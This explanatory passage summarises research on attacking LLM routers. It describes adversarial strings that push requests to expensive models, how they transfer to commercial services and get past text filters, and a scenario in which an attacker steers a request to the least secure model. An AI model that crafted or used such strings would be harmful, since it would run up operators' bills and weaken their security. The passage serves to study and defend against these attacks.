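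Many businesses already use several models, but to save money rather than for protection. A router is a small program that reads each request and sends easy ones to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. Its choice depends on text that the attacker may have written, even though it looks random to an outsider. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker can exploit this by finding short strings of text that make a router overestimate a request's difficulty. The same string worked on almost any request. Against four open-source routers and three sets of questions, the strings diverted to the expensive model 73% to 100% of the requests that would have gone to the cheap one. Adding a statement that the request was complex did not work well.

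Strings developed on one router also worked on others, and Shafran and colleagues misled commercial routing services. A filter for unnatural text did not stop the attack, because the search could produce strings that read more naturally. The team suggests watching for users whose requests reach the expensive model unusually often.

In their main scenario, the attacker wants better answers than they have paid for, or wants to run up the operator's bill. On school mathematics problems, diverting requests raised the share of correct answers from 44–50% to 63–67%. *RerouteGuard* (2026) warns of a more serious use, in which the attacker steers a request to the least secure model. Suppose an input fools two of a product's models 5% of the time and the third 50% of the time. The attacker succeeds 20% of the time if the product picks among the three at random, and 50% of the time if the attacker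 controls the router. A business can prevent this steering by choosing the model at random, since no input can influence the choice, but it then loses the savings a router is meant to provide.
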